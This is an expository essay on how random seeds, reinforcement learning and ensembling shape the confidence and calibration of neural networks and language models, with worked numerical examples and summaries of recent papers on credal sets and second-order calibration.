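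Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on a narrower task, and it takes little enough computation to repeat. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with about 355 million parameters, with five seeds per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the seed barely changed accuracy, which averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68.4% with a standard deviation of 2.83 points, and two runs differed on 21% of the questions.

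Seeds also matter when the starting network is much larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, more than the effect of any change to the data or the training recipe. With only three runs, that estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. All three runs still produced models that reasoned in Greek every time, as they were trained to do. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), by contrast, the way a model reached judgments depended on the seed. Across three seeds, scores on tests of cognitive bias varied somewhat more than scores on a standard knowledge test, and some biases nearly vanished under one seed but were strong under another.

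### What agreement between seeds can show

Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. When models in the set make conflicting predictions, this is called *predictive multiplicity*. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) place two models in the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on each of a list of performance measures. With a tolerance of one point of accuracy, for example, most of the BoolQ runs would count as equally good, and their scores would give no reason to prefer one run's answer to a disputed question.

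Ganesh and colleagues also distinguish arbitrary choices, such as the seed, from conventional choices, such as adopting a popular architecture without checking that it suits the task. Conventional choices make even different developers' models alike. Changing the seed leaves the conventional choices unchanged.

If a hundred training runs with different seeds all give "yes" a probability of 0.99, the training procedure fixes the answer. This rules out luck in the choice of seed and makes it more reasonable to use one network's output in place of the average over seeds. It doesn't show that the evidence fixes the answer, because all the runs share the same data, architecture and objective, and any of these could push every run the same way. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom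 mention the colour of a yellow one. A new seed wouldn't correct this, since each run would learn from the same sentences.

The same problem may be present in the BoolQ results. On average, two runs were both right on 82.44% of the questions and agreed on 94.78%, so they shared a wrong answer on 12.34%. Each run was wrong on about 15%, so when one run made a mistake, the other made the same mistake more than four times out of five. Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer key, and some may come from the pretrained network that all five runs started from.

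Testing whether the 0.99 depends on the evidence requires changing the training documents. An experimenter could remove half of the documents that bear on a question, or replace them with documents from another source, and see whether the 0.99 changes. Changing the architecture as well would show whether the answer depends on a conventional design choice.

If networks trained from different seeds disagree, the training procedure doesn't determine the answer. Each network could still have a precise credence, just as two people who disagree may each have a definite opinion. The disagreement could count as imprecise credence only if we treat the networks as one agent.

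### How reinforcement learning concentrates probability

After pretraining a language model on text, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses and then apply *reinforcement learning*. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score, or *reward*, may come from a check against a known solution or from a second model that rates the answer's quality.

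A common method, GRPO, works on a group of answers at a time. Suppose the network answers a sum eight times, six times correctly, and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each mistake. The average reward is 0.75, so a correct answer is 0.25 above the average and a mistake is 0.75 below it. The method also divides these differences by the standard deviation, which changes their size but not their signs. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the above-average answers and lowers it for the others. In the next round the network samples from the new distribution, so the favoured answer comes up more often and is reinforced further. Reinforcement on that sum stops only when all eight answers get the same reward.

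Log loss doesn't push this far, since its best output for a 0.6 chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose instead that the network must answer "rain" or "dry" and earns 1 for a correct forecast. If it answers "rain" with probability *r*, its expected reward is

0.6*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.4 + 0.2*r*,

which keeps rising until *r* = 1.

In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the objective as the expected reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the old model gave "rain" 0.6, setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives

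log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = log(0.6/0.4) + 0.2/λ,

with natural logarithms. For λ = 0.2 the best *r* is about 0.80, and for λ = 0.05 it is about 0.99. The entropy of the forecast falls from 0.97 bits to 0.72 bits in one case and to 0.09 bits in the other. The difference between them is due to a setting that a developer picked, and the chance of rain is 0.6 throughout.

Rewarding an answer to one question can also raise confidence on other questions. In the last layer of the network, the score of a token is the inner product of a weight vector for that token and a feature vector for the context. Rewarding "yes" in one context moves the weight vector for "yes" towards that context's feature vector. If a second context's feature vector points in a similar direction, the score of "yes" rises there too. Tomihari measured an average cosine similarity between feature vectors of 0.61 in a 2.8-billion-parameter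 Pythia model and 0.66 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

Tomihari proves that if no two feature vectors have a negative inner product, the part of a rewarded update that doesn't come from changes to the feature vectors raises the log probability of the sampled token more than that of any other token, in every context. Since the sampled tokens are mostly ones that already had high probability, this tends to make them even more probable. The rest of the update changes the feature vectors and can have different effects in different contexts. The proof therefore explains why networks generally become more confident, but not the result for any particular question.

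### Measured changes in entropy and calibration

Tomihari then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with GRPO, using rewards from a network that rates responses. The entropy of the response's first token fell steadily over training. First tokens are easy to compare because no earlier part of the response affects them, but they often depend on phrasing. For example, one prompt asks for a short description of two children playing with a ball on a beach, and lower first-token entropy there means the opening words are more predictable, not that the model is more certain of any fact.

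Mathematics problems are closer to questions of belief, since their answers are right or wrong. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 17,000 problems with checkable answers. Without any measures to prevent it, entropy dropped quickly to a low level. It also fell, but by less, on prompts outside mathematics.

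Several of their results show that entropy depends on details of the training procedure that have no bearing on whether an answer is true. GRPO uses clipping thresholds to limit how much each update can change a token's probability. When the team raised the upper threshold from the usual 0.2 to 0.28, entropy rose during training instead of falling. When they trained on fewer problems, entropy ended up lower, though one would expect it to be higher if low entropy reflected more evidence. When they added a term to the objective to hold entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a set of competition problems still improved and overtook that of the run in which entropy had collapsed.

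To study calibration, Jin and colleagues compared the average log probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before reinforcement learning, correct responses generally had higher values. Afterwards, the values were higher for both groups and the gap between them was narrower. An objective that encouraged low entropy made this effect worse, and one that encouraged high entropy made it milder. Some rise in confidence would be reasonable in a model that had become more accurate, but the rise for incorrect responses and the narrower gap are harder to justify. The measure is indirect because it averages over every token of a written solution, and a model may assign high probability to each token without being confident that the final number is right.

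*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examined larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The paper calls a model *entropy calibrated* if the entropy of its generated text equals its log loss on human text. Base models, which have only been pretrained, had too much entropy, and the excess grew as they generated more text. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, lowered the entropy but raised the log loss on human text. In the largest tuned models, entropy was too low. The effect was bigger for larger models in one family, but this pattern didn't hold across families.

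The rain forecast shows that entropy can fall while log loss rises. For an output of 0.6, the entropy and the expected log loss are both 0.97 bits. After reinforcement learning with λ = 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.09 bits but the expected loss rises to 2.56 bits. Better knowledge of the weather would have lowered the loss too, so the entropy must have fallen for another reason. This inference is less secure for tuned language models, because their developers no longer train them to continue text as its human writer would have.

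*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) summarises earlier findings that, on multiple-choice questions, base models are reasonably well calibrated and instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human ratings harm calibration even when accuracy improves. It also cites a finding that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. Who gave the answer is no evidence about whether it is true, unless one of them is known to be more reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the release reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so calibration in the newest systems is hard to judge from published documents. The report on GPT-4, an older model, did include some results.

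### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

Wagner and Abend argue in a position paper, revised in 2026, that some of these failures may come from using one output distribution for incompatible purposes. One is *distribution estimation*, which means matching the frequencies in some source, as pretraining does with text. Another is *response prediction*, which means returning one good answer. A user who wants to know how likely an event is needs a third thing, the probability of the event in the world.

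Three networks could have the same information about a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and still give different outputs. A network that continues text faithfully might give "heads" a probability of 0.7, because writers may mention heads more often than tails. A network meant to guess the next toss correctly should give "heads" a probability of 1. A network that reports the chance should write "60%".

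For example, after the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability a model gives "are" should match how often "are" comes next in ordinary text. If the prompt instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the model should give "are" nearly all the probability as long as it is the most frequent continuation, even if it is only slightly more frequent than "is". Wagner and Abend therefore object to studies that treat a gap between the two probabilities as a defect in the model.

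A network's output probability equals the probability of an event only if the network estimates that probability correctly and chooses its answers at random in proportion to the estimate. Choosing answers this way conflicts with accuracy. If the chance of rain is always 0.6, a forecaster who answers "rain" on a random 60% of days is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one who answers "rain" every day is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers will favour the second forecaster, whose output has zero entropy.

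Wagner and Abend conclude that reported overconfidence is often a "category error", because the probability of generating an answer was never supposed to match the probability that the answer is correct. This view fits the mathematics of reinforcement learning well but base models less well, because log loss rewards matching frequencies, and base models' probabilities on multiple-choice tests often match correctness fairly closely.

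Wagner and Abend also count the widespread finding of overconfidence as evidence for their account. That evidence is weak, because a network that really was overconfident would produce the same outputs. Separating the two explanations requires another measure of confidence, and they recommend asking the model to state the event's probability. If a network outputs "rain" with probability 0.99 but states a 60% chance, the output reflects its choice of answer. If it states 99%, the overconfidence looks real. The comparison is only as reliable as the stated probabilities, which Wagner and Abend concede are often poorly calibrated, though they argue that better training could fix this.

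### Knowledge brought out or confidence added

A fall in entropy is therefore not by itself a change in credence. The network's estimate can stay at 0.6 while its output rises from 0.6 before reinforcement learning to 0.99 after it. Its credence would change only if its revisions and choices shifted as well.

There is a good argument that the sharper output better reflects what the model knows. A base model imitates all kinds of writers, including those who get a sum wrong, so its output may be spread out even when the network contains what it needs to find the right answer. Reinforcement learning could then bring the output into line with knowledge that was already there. Tomihari cites two studies from 2025 in support. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly reweights solutions available to the base model, and Zhao and colleagues found that it amplifies patterns from pretraining.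 Tomihari's own results also support this. If one draws *N* responses from each model and keeps the one with the highest reward, the advantage of the model after reinforcement learning shrinks as *N* grows.

However, a model can produce a right answer without knowing it. A network that guesses at random among fifty options will also produce the right one if it tries often enough, and in the best-of-*N* comparison the reward function selects the answer. Even if the reply is correct and the model did know the answer, its credence was already high before training. Training would then have lowered the entropy and made the output a better guide to the credence, without changing the credence itself.

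The phrase "no new evidence" also needs qualifying, because the reward for a problem in the training set is evidence about its answer. Reinforcement learning may also teach a network to reason more carefully, which can justify greater confidence without any new observations, as working through a proof does for a person. The clearest cases are questions outside the training set that reasoning cannot settle.

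As a test, an experimenter could ask the network for the outcome of a fair coin toss, or of a lottery held after the training data ends, both before and after reinforcement learning. The network has no hidden knowledge of these outcomes for the training to bring out. If the probability of one answer still rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the training has concentrated the output for some other reason, whether or not the network states the correct odds when asked.

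If reinforcement learning brings out knowledge the model already has, then on questions with findable answers it should raise the probability of right answers more than that of wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that both rose and the gap between them narrowed, which counts against existing knowledge as a full explanation of their training run. An experimenter could also test for the knowledge before training by giving the base model a few worked examples in the prompt. If the model then concentrates on the same answers that reinforcement learning later favours, and does so mainly where they are correct, the case for existing knowledge is strong. Another test is to repeat the training with rewards assigned at random. If entropy fell just as far, the drop would not depend on which answers were right.

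## Ensemble studies: one averaged probability or a set of probabilities

Networks trained from different seeds can disagree, and anyone who uses several of them together has to decide how to interpret the disagreement. For example, three networks might give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. They could be samples from a second-order distribution over models, which would make the ensemble's probability their average, 0.75. Or they could generate a credal set, which would make the probability a range from 0.40 to 0.95.

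Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, summarises the case for averaging. Random starting weights, training noise and a penalty on large weights, which acts like a prior, make trained networks resemble samples from a Bayesian posterior over models. More plausible models therefore appear more often in the ensemble, so a plain average already gives them more weight. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, prefer sets because a distribution over models always assumes more than which models are plausible.

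### One bet and two kinds of evidence

A bet costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the answer is "yes". At the average probability it is worth $0.75, so an agent who averages should buy it. An agent with the credal set might follow *Γ-maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected value across the functions in the set. The lowest probability in the set is 0.40, at which buying the bet has an expected loss of $0.20, so this agent turns it down.

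Both agents would refuse to sell the same bet for $0.60. The averaging agent would lose $0.15 in expectation, while the credal agent considers the worst case for a seller, a probability of 0.95, where the expected loss is $0.35. Refusing to buy is weak evidence of a credal set, since an agent with a precise credence of 0.40 would also refuse to buy, though it would sell. Refusing both to buy and to sell is stronger evidence, but an agent with a precise credence near 0.60 might do the same if it disliked risk.

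The two readings also lead to different ways of learning. Imagine that the answer to an unrelated question comes in, and that the three networks had given it probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A Bayesian multiplies each network's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. They are now 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the average for the original question is

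0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.505.

At that probability the Bayesian no longer wants the bet. The standard rule for a credal set is to update each function separately and keep them all. The two questions are independent under each network's function, so the result leaves every network's probability unchanged. After three such results, the Bayesian's probability is 0.40 to two decimal places, while the range is still 0.40 to 0.95.

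Evidence about the question itself has a different effect. Suppose a witness says "yes", and all three networks treat that report as four times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. This multiplies each network's odds by four and raises their probabilities to 0.99, 0.97 and 0.73. The average rises to 0.92 and the lower probability to 0.73, so both agents buy the bet. The credal agent can learn from evidence that its members treat as relevant, but under this rule it never counts a member's poor record against that member.

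### Intervals and convex hulls

With two possible answers, the lower and upper probabilities of one answer describe the whole set. With three or more, there are two common ways to build the set. The first includes every distribution that keeps each answer's probability between the smallest and largest that any ensemble member gives it. The second, the *convex hull*, consists of every possible weighted average of the members' distributions.

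Suppose one network gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Both networks make A more likely than B by 0.1, and so does every weighted average in their convex hull. Taken separately, the answers' probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.5 for A, 0.2 to 0.4 for B and 0.1 to 0.5 for C. These intervals also allow a distribution of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which makes B more likely than A.

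Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the hull always lies inside the set built from intervals. They use the intervals anyway, as do Löhr and colleagues, who concede that this makes the sets larger than necessary but say it simplifies the computation. Both constructions give the same lower and upper probability for a single answer, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged.

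### Credal sets from fine-tuned language models

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* applies the second reading to three open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model and training dataset, the team trained five *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change a network's behaviour while its original weights stay frozen. The team deliberately gave the adapters different sizes and learning rates, had them modify different parts of the network, and trained them on different random resamples of the data.

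Under a rule called *interval dominance*, the system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns every answer whose upper probability is at least as high as the highest lower probability. When the three networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the lower probability of "yes" is 0.40 and the upper probability of "no" is 0.60, so the system would return both. If there are only two possible answers, the system gives a single answer only when every member of the ensemble gives that answer a probability above 0.5.

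Interval dominance is the most cautious of the standard rules. In the example with A, B and C, the highest lower probability is 0.3 and all three upper probabilities exceed it, so the rule keeps all three answers. A less cautious rule, *maximality*, drops any answer if some other answer has a higher probability under every function in the set. It would drop B if applied to the hull.

Open-ended questions need an extra step because adapters can differ in wording alone. One question was what people make for the festival of Diwali. The probability of the first token "special" ranged from 0.03 under one adapter to 0.94 under another, but the first adapter gave a higher probability to "Special" with a capital letter. The system therefore generates likely complete answers, groups those that all five adapters classify as equivalent, and adds up each adapter's probability for the group. For the Diwali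 question, these totals ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. To allow for answers that the search missed, the system adds their total probability to every upper bound.

The team tested the system on four-option science questions (OpenBookQA), questions about a passage (CoQA) and factual trivia (TriviaQA). It then replaced or altered the supporting fact or passage to see whether the system became more cautious. The ranges below cover the three models.

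| Questions | Evidence | Given a single answer | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Intact | 87–92% | 96–99% |
| OpenBookQA | Corrupted | 65–71% | 89–96% |
| CoQA | Intact | 31–48% | 91–96% |
| CoQA | Corrupted | 4–8% | 22–33% |
| TriviaQA | Passage intact | 1–6% | 94–100% |
| TriviaQA | No passage | 24–46% | 95–96% |

The system held back when the evidence was wrong, although nobody had tuned a threshold for this. The single answers it still gave were less reliable. On CoQA questions with corrupted passages, the three models gave 37 such answers, and only about 11 were right. The figures for TriviaQA with intact passages are very low because one adapter wrote its answers in lower case while the others capitalised them, which spread the probability over more variants than the search could cover.

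Much of the benefit came from having five adapters, however they were combined. When the Gemma model answered only the 80% of CoQA questions on which it was most confident, its accuracy was 79.5% if confidence was ranked by a single network's entropy, 84.5% if by the entropy of the adapters' average, and 85% if by the lower probability. The lower probability beat the average's entropy by about 8 points in two cases, but ranking by mutual information, which comes from the same average, closed more than half of each gap. On TriviaQA without passages, the average did 4 points better for one model. The paper therefore credits the credal set with the decision about when to answer, and the ensemble with most of the ability to tell good answers from bad.

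The team also checked the intervals against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. It sorted the questions into bins by the midpoint of the chosen answer's interval, and accuracy fell within the bin's average interval in 24 of 30 bins. Many of those intervals were wide, averaging 0.40 to 0.48, so accuracy could easily fall inside them. The most confident bins held 58% to 88% of the questions, and their intervals were only 0.02 to 0.04 wide. On those questions, five deliberately varied adapters agreed closely enough for their answers to count as sharp at a tolerance of 0.02. The adapters were also slightly overconfident there, with accuracy just below the interval in four of the six combinations of model and test.

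Adapters may agree closely because they share a pretrained network, in which case they also share its mistakes. Safety training can also produce agreement. The Gemma system gave a single answer, a refusal, to 97% of harmful requests, but gave single answers to only 38% of ordinary ones.

### Which networks belong in the set

The width of the intervals depends on which networks the team chooses to train. When the team increased the number of adapters for the Llama model from two to five, using the same data and questions, the share of development questions on which a single first token remained fell from 39% to 27%.

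A principled way to choose members is to compare how well they fit the data. Löhr and colleagues use the *relative likelihood* of a model *h*,

γ(*h*) = *L*(*h*)/*L*(*h*\*),

where *L* is the probability that a model gives to the observed data and *h*\* is the model for which this is highest. The credal set contains every model with a relative likelihood of at least α, a cut-off between 0 and 1. Ten tosses with six heads fit a bias of 0.6 best, and a fair coin has a relative likelihood of 0.5¹⁰/(0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴), or about 0.82. With α = 0.9, the set runs from about 0.53 to 0.67 and excludes the fair coin. With α = 0.1, it runs from about 0.27 to 0.87.

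Unlike the range of an ensemble, this set depends on how well each member has predicted the data. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the set for α = 0.1 narrows to between 0.57 and 0.63. In the betting example, the first two networks gave the answer to the unrelated question a probability of 0.1 and the third gave it 0.8, so the first two each have a relative likelihood of 0.125. A cut-off of 0.2 would remove them and leave only the network at 0.40.

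However, the rule is far too strict for language models if applied literally, because likelihoods multiply over all the data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, final losses typically varied between seeds by about 0.008 per token. Over a million tokens, that gap makes one network's likelihood about *e*⁸⁰⁰⁰ times the other's, so no reasonable cut-off would keep both. Comparing average likelihoods per token would avoid this, but the meaning of α would then depend on that convention as well.

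Searching every possible network is infeasible, so Löhr and colleagues train an ensemble and stop each member at a different relative likelihood between α and 1. Ordinary training would leave the members clustered near the best model. To spread them out, the method initializes each network to assign nearly all probability to a particular class, so the members' predictions start as far apart as possible and move closer together during training.

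Wang and colleagues object that networks which differ only in their random seed mainly measure the randomness of training. They want each member to represent a different assumption about how future data might differ from the training data. One member trains on every example, while others train only on the highest-loss examples in each batch, with the most selective using the hardest half. The paper reports that this method detects unfamiliar images better than earlier credal methods. Because the resulting range measures something different from a range over seeds, an experimenter who built both sets could get two different lower probabilities for the same answer.

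### Testing whether the set contains the truth

For most data, nobody knows the true probability of each label, so it is hard to check whether a predicted set contains it. Löhr and colleagues use datasets in which many people labelled the same item. In one, a hundred people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers use the share of people who chose each label in place of the true distribution. A method's *coverage* is the proportion of items whose human distribution lies inside the predicted set.

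Making the sets larger easily raises coverage, so the comparison also includes their average width. An existing method that built hulls from ordinary ensembles produced small sets with low coverage. Lowering the cut-off α in the new method raised coverage and widened the sets, but the widest sets worked poorly for detecting unfamiliar images. In one test, classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles were shown house numbers. The probability that a random house number was ranked as more uncertain than a random familiar image was 0.95 with α = 1 and 0.58 with α = 0.2, where guessing would give 0.5. The best α therefore depends on whether the sets are meant to provide coverage or detect unfamiliar images.

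Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) address the more usual case of one label per input in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*. If the convex hull of the members' predictions always contains the true distribution, then some weighting of the members matches it for every input, and that weighted prediction is calibrated. If no weighting is calibrated, the hull excludes the true distribution for at least some inputs. They train another network to choose weights for each input, then compare the calibration error of the weighted prediction with the error that chance would produce if the labels followed that prediction.

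An earlier test allowed only one weighting for all inputs, so it could wrongly reject an ensemble in which one forecaster is right in winter and another in summer. Letting the weights vary fixes this, but passing the test still doesn't show that the true chance lies within the range of the forecasts. If the chance of rain alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 from day to day, and two forecasters always give 0.4 and 0.6, their even average of 0.5 is calibrated even though the true chance is never between 0.4 and 0.6.

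These tests also measure the accuracy of a set, whereas a credal set is supposed to represent an agent's beliefs. An agent's imprecise credence can leave out the truth, just as a precise credence can be wrong. And a set that contains the truth may not affect what the system does.

### Disagreement between large ensembles

Averaging networks' predictions before comparing them can also make the networks appear to agree. Kirsch divides a large collection of networks into groups, averages the predictions within each group and measures the mutual information between group and answer. When the networks all come from the same training procedure, each group's average approaches the same expected prediction as the groups grow, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. Kirsch calls this *epistemic uncertainty collapse*.

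The individual networks may still disagree as much as before. The total mutual information is the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them, and only the disagreement between groups vanishes as the groups grow. If a training procedure is equally likely to produce a network at 0.99 or at 0.01, the mutual information across single networks is 0.92 bits. Averages of 100 such networks typically fall within about 0.05 of 0.5, and the mutual information across those averages is about 0.007 bits. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that training determines the answer, because the only remaining sign of disagreement would be the averages' entropy, which is close to 1 bit.

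Kirsch shows the collapse with 24 image classifiers divided into groups of 1 to 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with one another about images unlike the training data, and their disagreement became a slightly worse signal that an image was unfamiliar. Random forests, which are already ensembles of decision trees, behaved the same way on a small regression problem.

### Wide networks as hidden ensembles

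Kirsch then suggests that a single wide network may already be an ensemble. Each layer combines the outputs of many units, and this combining may average over hidden sub-models much as an explicit ensemble averages over networks. If so, an ensemble of wide networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members should agree more as they get wider.

To test this, he trained sets of ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and varied their width. At 128 times the base width, the mean mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement, was 76% lower on new digits and 52% lower on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen. Accuracy on digits rose only from 98% to 98.5%. On clothing, the disagreement was no lower at 128 times the base width than at 32 times. The remaining disagreement also distinguished clothing from digits slightly better than the larger disagreement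 among narrow networks did.

Kirsch calls implicit ensembling one possible explanation for the pattern and says there may be others. He also discusses a theory of infinitely wide networks in which, under suitable conditions, every random initialization leads to the same function, but he calls its link to his hypothesis speculative.

A more direct test is to look for the sub-models. Kirsch took a digit classifier at 64 times the base width and trained ten masks, each of which keeps only some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The training objective rewarded masks for differing from one another and for leaving a sub-network with a low training loss. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the base width.

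The result is notable for one set of weights, but it supports the hypothesis only weakly. The comparison networks were as wide as the original, so their disagreement had already shrunk, and matching it doesn't recover the greater disagreement among narrow networks. The objective also required the masks to differ, so the extraction may have created some of the disagreement it was meant to find. Repeating the extraction at several widths would test the hypothesis better. If wide networks hide the disagreement that narrow ones show, their sub-networks should disagree about as much as narrow networks do.

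For larger image classifiers, Kirsch removed the pooling step near the output that averages information from different regions of the picture. This gives a separate prediction for each region. In one family of models, disagreement among 49 regions predicted the classifier's errors better than the original network's entropy did, but calibration was worse. Most of the advantage in predicting errors disappeared after he rescaled the models' confidence, and he calls the overall results "mixed but promising". Regions can also disagree because they show different things, such as a dog in one and only grass in another, which has little to do with which model is right.

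Even if a wide network contains sub-models, its low entropy does not limit their disagreement as it would for a true model average, because pooling averages their scores before the softmax is applied. For example, if the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no" by 10 in one sub-model and falls short of it by 0.8 in another, the average gap is 4.6 and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. The sub-models' own probabilities for "yes" would be 0.99995 and 0.31. A Bayesian's average of these would be only 0.65, which is much less sharp than the network's output. Kirsch did not test language models, so it is unknown how far any of this applies to them.

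### Is an ensemble a credal set in disguise?

An ensemble produces several probabilities but does not determine how to use them. A system that bets on their average acts on a single number. The system in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* more plausibly uses a credal set, because it withholds a single answer when the intervals overlap.

Even there, the evidence is weaker than it looks. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses κ and abstaining earns nothing, then under Γ-maximin the system should answer when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). For κ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and in the paper, answering whenever the lower probability reached 0.5 matched interval dominance on at least 98.4% of open-ended prompts in every setting. A cautious agent with a precise credence equal to the lower probability would therefore answer and abstain on almost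 exactly the same prompts. Only further choices, such as whether the system would take the other side of a bet, could distinguish that agent from one with a set of probabilities.

The averaged ensemble may not qualify as a sharp believer either. Ordinary averaging gives the networks equal weight for every prompt. In the example with the unrelated question, a single probability function for the whole ensemble would have to fall from 0.75 to 0.505 once the answer is given. The equally weighted ensemble stays at 0.75 because no individual network changes its probability. It gives a single number each time, but no single probability function fits both its first answers and its revised one to within 0.05. To behave like a Bayesian, the ensemble would need to reweight its networks according to how well they predicted the new evidence.

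The credal reading depends just as much on choices made outside the networks. Without the network at 0.40, the range would be 0.90 to 0.95, and even the most cautious agent would pay $0.60 for the bet. Whether the ensemble includes that network may depend on how many training runs the budget allowed. A range can count as the system's own credence only if the system has some basis for including those networks and uses the range when it revises its beliefs or acts.

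## Repeated-answer experiments: measuring what a single network knows about its ignorance

An ensemble's range depends on which networks someone chose to train. Another approach compares a single network with data instead of with other networks. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network on questions that each have two independent answers, then measure how much seeing one answer changes the network's prediction of the other.

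### Predicting the second answer

Each training example consists of a question and two answers from people who did not confer, such as two doctors reading the same X-ray. The network predicts the first answer from the question alone, then predicts the second from the question and the first answer. The loss is the sum of the log losses on the two predictions.

After training, the experimenter needs no more human answers. She asks the network a new question and reads off the probability of "yes". Then she adds "yes" to the input, as though a person had given that answer, and reads off the probability that a second person would also answer "yes".

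Johnson and colleagues call a change between the two readings "cheating", by analogy with a student who copies from a neighbour. A student who knows the material gains nothing by copying. Similarly, if a network already has the right probability for a question, seeing one person's answer doesn't improve its prediction of the second person's, because the two people answer independently.

Let *P* be the true probability that a person answers "yes" to a given question. The network can't tell some questions apart, so *P* may vary among questions that get the same output. If the network is calibrated, its probability of one "yes" is the average of *P* over those questions, and its probability of two is the average of *P*². The variance of *P* is therefore

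Var(*P*) = E[*P*²] − E[*P*]² = *p*(yes) × [*p*(yes | yes) − *p*(yes)].

Suppose the first reading is 0.9. If the second is also 0.9, the variance is zero, and the network's output implies that nine people in ten would answer "yes" to this question. If the second reading is 0.99, the variance is 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.81 = 0.081. The maximum is 0.09, which occurs when everyone agrees on the answer to each question but the network doesn't know which answer it is. The entropy of the first answer is 0.47 bits whether the second reading is 0.9 or 0.99.

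The variance is 0.081 if, for example, *P* is 0.99 for ten questions out of eleven and zero for the eleventh. If the experimenter then inserts "no" as the first answer, the probability that the second answer is "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.09.

For a network that starts at 0.99, inserting "no" reveals much more than inserting "yes". Inserting "yes" can raise the probability by at most 0.01, while inserting "no" could leave it at 0.99 or lower it almost to zero. But the network has had less training on inserted "no"s, because at that level of confidence only about one training pair in a hundred begins with "no".

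Sampling an ordinary language model twice is no substitute for a repeated-answer experiment, because both samples start from the same prompt and the first can't affect the second. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore uses disagreement with other models to estimate uncertainty about the weights.

### Second-order calibration

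Ordinary calibration requires a network's probability to match the average of the true probabilities over the questions it treats alike. *Second-order calibration* also requires the network to estimate correctly how much the true probabilities vary among those questions. When there are more than two possible answers, the network must estimate the covariances between the answers' probabilities as well as their variances.

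Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated on pairs of answers if and only if the probabilities and covariances derived from its pair predictions are second-order calibrated. Since log loss on pairs rewards calibration on pairs, standard training can in principle achieve second-order calibration.

The theorem's only assumption about how people produce their answers is that the two answers to a question are independent. A single answer per question can't support such a result. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, using the example of X-rays for which a network gives a 50% probability that the patient needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't. One label per scan gives an even split in both cases. With two labels per scan, the labels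 disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

Pair prediction is judged against the data, so it can catch a mistake that every network in an ensemble shares. Johnson and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which the true probability varies too rapidly in one region for the models to fit. The networks in an ensemble all learned the same poor fit there, with low estimated uncertainty. The pair predictor also fitted that region badly, but its variance matched the size of its error.

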